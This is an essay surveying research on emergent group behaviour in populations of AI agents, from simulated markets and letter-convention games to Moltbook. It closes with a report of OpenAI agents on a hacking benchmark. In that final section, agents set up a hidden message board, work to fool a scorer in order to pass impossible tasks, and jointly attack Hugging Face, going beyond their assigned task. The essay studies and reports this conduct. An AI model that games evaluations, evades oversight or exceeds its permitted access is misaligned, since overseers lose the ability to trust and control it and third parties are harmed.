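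*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that shows this happening with AI agents. Each population had 20 agents that ran the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for any answer. One market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. Another ignored mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

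Over ten runs, accuracy in the market that fined mistakes rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Agents that write less also do less of the working that leads to a correct answer. The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have been trying to increase profits. In a third condition, the experimenters removed agents at random, and accuracy rose to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but it makes it unlikely that the rewording alone caused the fall in the market that charged for tokens.

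Pilgrim and colleagues describe this as optimisation above the level of the individual agent. In Hermida and Okasha's terms, brevity was an adaptation and inaccuracy was a by-product, like the predators that the bird of paradise attracts. The experimenters controlled every payment and every copy, yet the population acquired a harmful tendency that nobody had asked for, though not a goal of being wrong.

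### How close is uncontrolled evolution?

In 2026, biologists and philosophers disagreed about how soon AI systems might escape the breeder's control. In April, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that "evolvable AI" might soon emerge from current trends. As quoted in The NESS (2026), they define it as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they expect selection to increase such systems' cognitive capacity, which could weaken people's control over them.

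Boudry replied that they had overstated how close a dangerous Darwinian process is. On his blog, he points to computer viruses and worms, which have spread between machines since the 1980s without taking over the internet. That is good evidence that the ability to spread isn't enough to take over, but weaker evidence about systems that could write their own code and adapt to defences, which the early viruses couldn't do.

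Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This supports taking such measures now, but it doesn't show that the danger is near, the claim Boudry had disputed.

A more practical proposal is to measure how far a given system can evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, praise Müller and colleagues for distinguishing "breeder" settings, in which people control how the systems evolve, from open "ecosystem" settings, but argue that regulators can't use the distinction without measurable thresholds. They suggest assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model can do. Arthur's conditions suggest some measurements, such as how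 much a group's notes change between restarts and how long groups with different habits last.

### Losing a feedback instead of gaining a goal

AI systems could also change what a society pursues without evolving. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought, so they can't keep running if they neglect people too badly. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs customers with wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has earned about 60% of American national income for over a century.

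This dependence acts as a stabilising feedback that nobody designed. If AI systems do most of the work, the feedback weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from automation can spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. This can all happen without an AI system that seeks power or a sudden jump in ability.

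Their argument about culture resembles Lewontin's example of the myxoma virus, whose deadliest strains died out with the rabbits they killed. Harmful beliefs and practices have faced a similar limit, because communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail. If AI systems could store and spread an ideology by themselves, it could survive without human believers.

Sydney, a chatbot personality, is a small example of a pattern that machines help to preserve. It appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and was sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave the same way. They say the actual harm has been small. Sydney's survival has not depended on any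 one system, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the pattern itself and how much to people's interest in Sydney.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues' broader argument includes only feedbacks that make the problem worse. They leave out those that could slow it, such as protest, political conflict and changes in how people interpret what AI is doing to them. He thinks history makes it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as they describe.

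Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist. They argue that the pressures in each system spread to the others, so people who use the state to protect their jobs would find that companies had influenced the state as well. Resistance could fail in this way, but whether it would depends, as with Daisyworld, on which feedbacks are stronger, and nobody has measured that for a whole society.

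If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the economy would lose one of the things that made it serve people, but it wouldn't necessarily acquire a goal of its own. Its behavior would then depend on what the remaining companies and AI systems happened to reward. The harm could be just as great, but giving the systems better goals might not prevent it.

### How AI populations differ from a biosphere

The strongest objection to Gaia as an adaptation is that there is only one Earth, but this objection mostly doesn't apply to AI populations. Researchers can start many groups from the same instructions and run them under different rules, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with 30 populations. Researchers can also record every message and retirement to check whether groups with a certain habit lasted longer because of it or by luck. Hermida and Okasha said that this check was impossible with a single biosphere.

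People can also copy a whole group of AI systems at once, with its members, instructions and shared notes. The copy resembles its single parent group, whereas a regrown forest has too many parents to resemble any particular old forest. The group's members are also passed on together, like the bacteria that came to live inside complex cells, so they have less opportunity to benefit at the group's expense. Selection among groups could therefore be much stronger for AI systems than it usually is in nature.

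This advantage is somewhat smaller than it looks. Groups built on the same language model aren't independent cases, because a habit they share may come from the model's training. Pilgrim and colleagues faced a similar problem with agents that inherited one another's instructions, so they treated each run, rather than each agent, as one piece of evidence.

People are also involved at nearly every stage. They train the models, write the instructions, decide what counts as failure and retire the groups they don't like. Few outcomes will arise without any human choices, but many could still have an overall result that nobody chose. In the deployment example, each user decided about one group, and half the surviving groups ended up hard to leave. AI populations are therefore more like the pots of soil whose microbes experimenters bred than like a wild ecosystem, except that thousands of people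 are doing the selecting and no one is monitoring the whole population.

The largest claims also bring back the problem of a population of one, because Critch's production web and the society that Kulveit and colleagues describe would involve the whole world economy, and there is only one. Researchers can partly get around this by comparing countries that adopt different rules. But in one version of Critch's story, countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind, so the differences researchers would compare disappear.

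## What have experiments and incidents with many AI agents shown?

To tell whether a group of AI agents has picked up something like a goal of its own, it isn't enough to see the members behave alike. The group has a goal-like dynamic of its own if it meets three conditions:

1. Return: the group goes back to some state after a disturbance.
2. Upkeep: interactions among the members maintain that state.
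3. Independence: the state isn't already in the members' instructions, training or scoring.

If a company tells a hundred agents to be polite, they will all become polite again after an insult, but each would do so without the others, and the company asked for it. The steady $5 price among trading agents meets all three conditions, so this test is easier to pass than those set by stricter accounts of goals. Passing it shows only that the group's behavior looks goal-directed.

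### Programs that began to copy themselves

An early experiment on this question, reported in *Computational Life* (2024), used random programs instead of language models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago filled simple computing environments with these programs, none of which could copy itself. The programs interacted at random and could modify themselves. The researchers didn't score the programs, yet self-copying ones tended to arise, with or without random background mutations, and more complex dynamics followed.

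The result is good evidence for independence, because nobody asked for copying or rewarded it. But individual programs do the copying, so the experiment shows natural selection starting among the members, not the whole population maintaining a state. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) adds that a fixed interpreter ran all the programs, so their rules of interaction could not evolve.

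### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models would form conventions, as people do with handshakes. Each population had 24 copies of the same model. At each step, two agents chosen at random each picked one of ten letters. Both earned 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five meetings, but its prompt didn't say that it belonged to a population, and nothing rewarded the population for agreeing.

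Populations of agents built on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on one letter by round 15. Populations built on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agreed about as quickly as populations of 24, and a mathematical model without a language model produced a similar curve, so agents don't need to be clever to reach this kind of agreement.

The agents maintained their agreement through the histories they gave one another. Choosing between the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time. An agent with memory repeated the winning letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched letters 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

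Independence is harder to judge, because everything a group does depends somehow on what its members are like. One test is whether groups of identical members can end up in different states. When Llama 3 agents chose between F and J, 24 of 40 runs settled on F and the rest on J. The model, instructions and scoring were the same in every run, so chance early meetings must have decided the outcome.

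Between Q and M, however, all 40 Llama 3 runs settled on M, although single agents had shown no significant preference. Ashery and colleagues traced this sort of bias in Llama 3.1. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56% of the time in their third meeting. Later agents then met M more often, which made them even more likely to choose it. The population's preference for M emerged from interaction, but it came from how the model responds to its history, so the model's training had partly determined the result. Testing single agents before they had any history could not reveal this bias.

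To test how firmly a population held its convention, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter. The rest switched only if there were enough of these agents. The share needed ranged from 2%, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations that started in agreement on Q drifted to M even without added agents, whereas agents that strayed from M tended to go back to it.

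So the convention on M meets the return condition for some models and small disturbances. But the committed agents stayed in the population, so the experiment mostly tested resistance to steady pressure, not recovery after the pressure stops. A convention is also a very minimal goal, since the agents did nothing to bring M about except play it.

### Guessing a number together

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for coordination that belongs to a group and not to any member. Groups of ten agents guessed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

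The task is hard for agents that all think alike. Suppose the target is 100 and ten agents each guess 12. The total is 120, so they all drop to 8, the total falls to 80, and they all go back up. The group succeeds only if some agents keep their guesses while others adjust.

Riedl measured coordination with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If two agents each write 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is whether they differ, then seeing one agent's digit tells an observer nothing about the outcome, while seeing both reveals it completely. The information belongs to the pair. For a whole group, one of Riedl's measures was

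score = *I*(error now; next error) − sum over agents of *I*(agent's guess now; next error)

where *I* is mutual information and the error is the gap between the group's total and the target. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the members' guesses do when taken separately.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions: the rules alone, the rules with an invented personality for each agent, and the rules with personalities and advice to think about what others might do. He compared the scores with those from data in which he had mixed up who made which guess or shifted the guesses in time. Pooled across groups, the scores were above chance under all three sets of instructions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than chance would produce, so the claim depends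 on the pooled tests.

Agents' guesses became stably aligned with the group's error only when the agents were advised to think about others. The advice didn't significantly raise the overall success rate, though groups did better when they had both alignment and distinct roles. Three other models gave similar results, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

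This meets the upkeep condition better than it meets the other two. The target came from the task, and the stable pattern came from a sentence in the prompt. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the advice as steering groups into "a deep basin of attraction", but Riedl inferred stability from how predictable the groups were, without disturbing them to test it. The method is still valuable because it can distinguish a group with its own structure from a crowd of similar agents.

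### Groups that researchers disturbed

Other studies disturbed their groups. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), groups of language models talked for 200 rounds and settled into a narrow range of meanings. The experimenters repeatedly added unrelated passages to the agents' prompts. In three runs, the passages temporarily shifted the conversation out of that range, but they never made it lastingly more varied.

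That is a clear case of returning to a state nobody would want. But the passages never entered the agents' memories, so the old conversation was intact when each disturbance ended. The models' training may also make them drift towards similar text whether or not they are talking to each other, and disturbing the prompts can't rule that out.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) came closer to replacing a group's members. Its experiments used 32 agents that organised their own work, and removed some at random, removed the best-connected ones, or swapped the models behind a quarter of them. Each time, the quality of the group's work recovered within one iteration. So a pattern of organisation can survive a change of members, much as the nitrogen cycle survives a change of microbes. But the experiment fails the independence condition, because the quality was measured on an assigned task.

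*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared how well groups of people and groups of language models kept cooperating through shocks. The human groups were consistently more resilient. Letting the language models send messages helped them recover from moderate shocks, though not from the most severe ones. The upkeep condition requires communication to make a difference to recovery, and here it did. But the experimenters had chosen cooperation as the thing to preserve.

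### Societies that run for weeks

Most of these experiments end quickly, and a group may need longer to develop habits of its own. *Emergence World* (2026) ran a society of agents continuously for 15 days. It compares this with Smallville, an earlier simulated town that ran for up to seven simulated days, and Project Sid, which ran for four hours. Researchers can use the platform to compare worlds where every agent runs on the same model with worlds that mix models from different companies, which helps to separate a model's habits from a society's. The agents could also vote to create or delete agents, but these changes in membership are part of the society's own behaviour, not a disturbance from outside.

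*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) ran the same world of 50 agents several times, with the same fixed personalities, for about 700 simulated hours each time. The agents wrote their own memories, so the same character could have a very different history in each run. The network of who dealt with whom shrank into lasting pairs. The researchers questioned copies of the agents to avoid influencing the simulated world.

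If the same pattern appears in runs with different histories, no particular chain of events can be responsible for it. The pattern then looks more like the preference for M than the choice between F and J, with something in the models or the set-up favouring it. Repeated runs show that a society reaches a pattern, but not that it would restore the pattern if someone broke up the pairs.

### Moltbook

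Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit but meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. It gave researchers far larger groups of agents to study than any laboratory had. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns known from human social media, and some distinctive ones.

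The most relevant finding comes from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities, and enforced those norms on agents from other communities. Enforcement could act as negative feedback by countering departures from the norm. If it does, Moltbook's communities would meet the conditions of return and upkeep.

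*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that studies of language-model societies too often treat similar behaviour as proof of a norm. People who follow a norm expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't, but agents may behave alike for other reasons, such as having learned from the same text. The paper proposes measuring the agents' expectations directly, using a game in which each player can contribute to a common pool or hold back.

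Moltbook is also a poor place to check independence. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so agents on a site modelled on Reddit may reproduce how people behave on Reddit. It is also unclear who was posting. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a site with over two million registered agents and no human users, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* mentions continuing debate about human presence. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that called Moltbook a network "any human can control".

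Researchers can't rerun Moltbook with one thing changed. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) applies robustness experiments to the network of interactions on Moltbook. Such experiments usually delete points from a recorded network and check whether the rest stays connected. They don't show whether the remaining agents would form new connections.

Personas that pass from one chatbot to another raise the same difficulty about independence. Other companies' models can reproduce Sydney, the Bing persona, but they learned it from their training data.

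### The OpenAI agents' message board

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks used to evaluate AI systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the others on GPT-5.6 Sol.

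The group's aim came mostly from its members' own tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and soon found how to produce the right answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but most of the group's effort went into fooling it, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn about it.

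Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons 100 agents gave around the time they joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
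| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting their task's target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The group did change how its members pursued that aim. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack joined in, and some dropped other projects to do so. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents nearing the end of their budgets ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the results. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective." Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

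The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own scores is the best candidate for something that the group added. Nothing in the ExploitGym tasks instructed them to do this. But the investigators also report that a researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that training explains the sacrifices, they fail the independence condition too. Checking this was outside the investigation's scope.

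The incident also included two accidental disturbances. Agents had already been leaving messages for one another in June. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system they were using and, by its own account, erased everything on the board. New runs began the next day, and by the evening of 8 July the new agents had created two message boards, the second without knowing about the first. Because the agents were new and no messages had survived, the earlier group can't have been maintaining the behaviour. It evidently came from the models and their situation.

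Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them. The attack dwindled, and on the 13th Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. By then some agents had begun to sign their messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. A later wave of agents found the board and adopted the practice. The messages had preserved this practice after many of its users were gone, but it was a tool rather than an aim.

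These conclusions are tentative. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, found that it made errors, and had no time to check the labels in the table carefully. They also studied only agents that used the board. Comparing them with agents that had equally impossible tasks but never found the board would show much more clearly what the group contributed.

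### Replacing the members

None of these studies both pushes a group out of a state that nobody assigned and replaces the group's members. A study that did both would test the three conditions together.

Researchers could start many groups of agents from identical instructions and wait until each had settled on a letter. They could disturb some groups and then remove the disturbance, to test whether those groups return to their earlier letter. In others, they could stop the members from communicating, to test whether communication maintains the letter. In the rest, they could replace the members one at a time with fresh copies of the same model, with empty memories, until no originals were left. If some groups had settled on F and others on J, and each kept its letter after all its members had been replaced, the letter couldn't be a property of the individual members, because they would be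 interchangeable. If every group ended up with the same letter, the model's training would be the likelier source.

The letter game would be an easy place to begin, and its outcome isn't obvious. A newcomer to a population that agrees on M has no memory, so it will play Q about half the time and then almost certainly switch to M. But the established agent it met has also failed to match, and might switch to Q. In measurements on Llama 3.1, an agent that had matched on M once and then met a Q switched to Q 84% of the time. An agent that remembers five meetings might be less likely to switch. If it isn't, a few newcomers could unsettle a convention that the original members would have kept indefinitely.

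The same experiment is possible with richer societies. The researchers who ran the 50-agent worlds saved each agent's complete state along the way, so they could in principle restart a society many times from the same moment, changing one thing each time. They could also use newer models. Ashery and colleagues and Riedl used models several generations older than those on the OpenAI message board, and these older models may be poor guides to how readily newer agents organise themselves.
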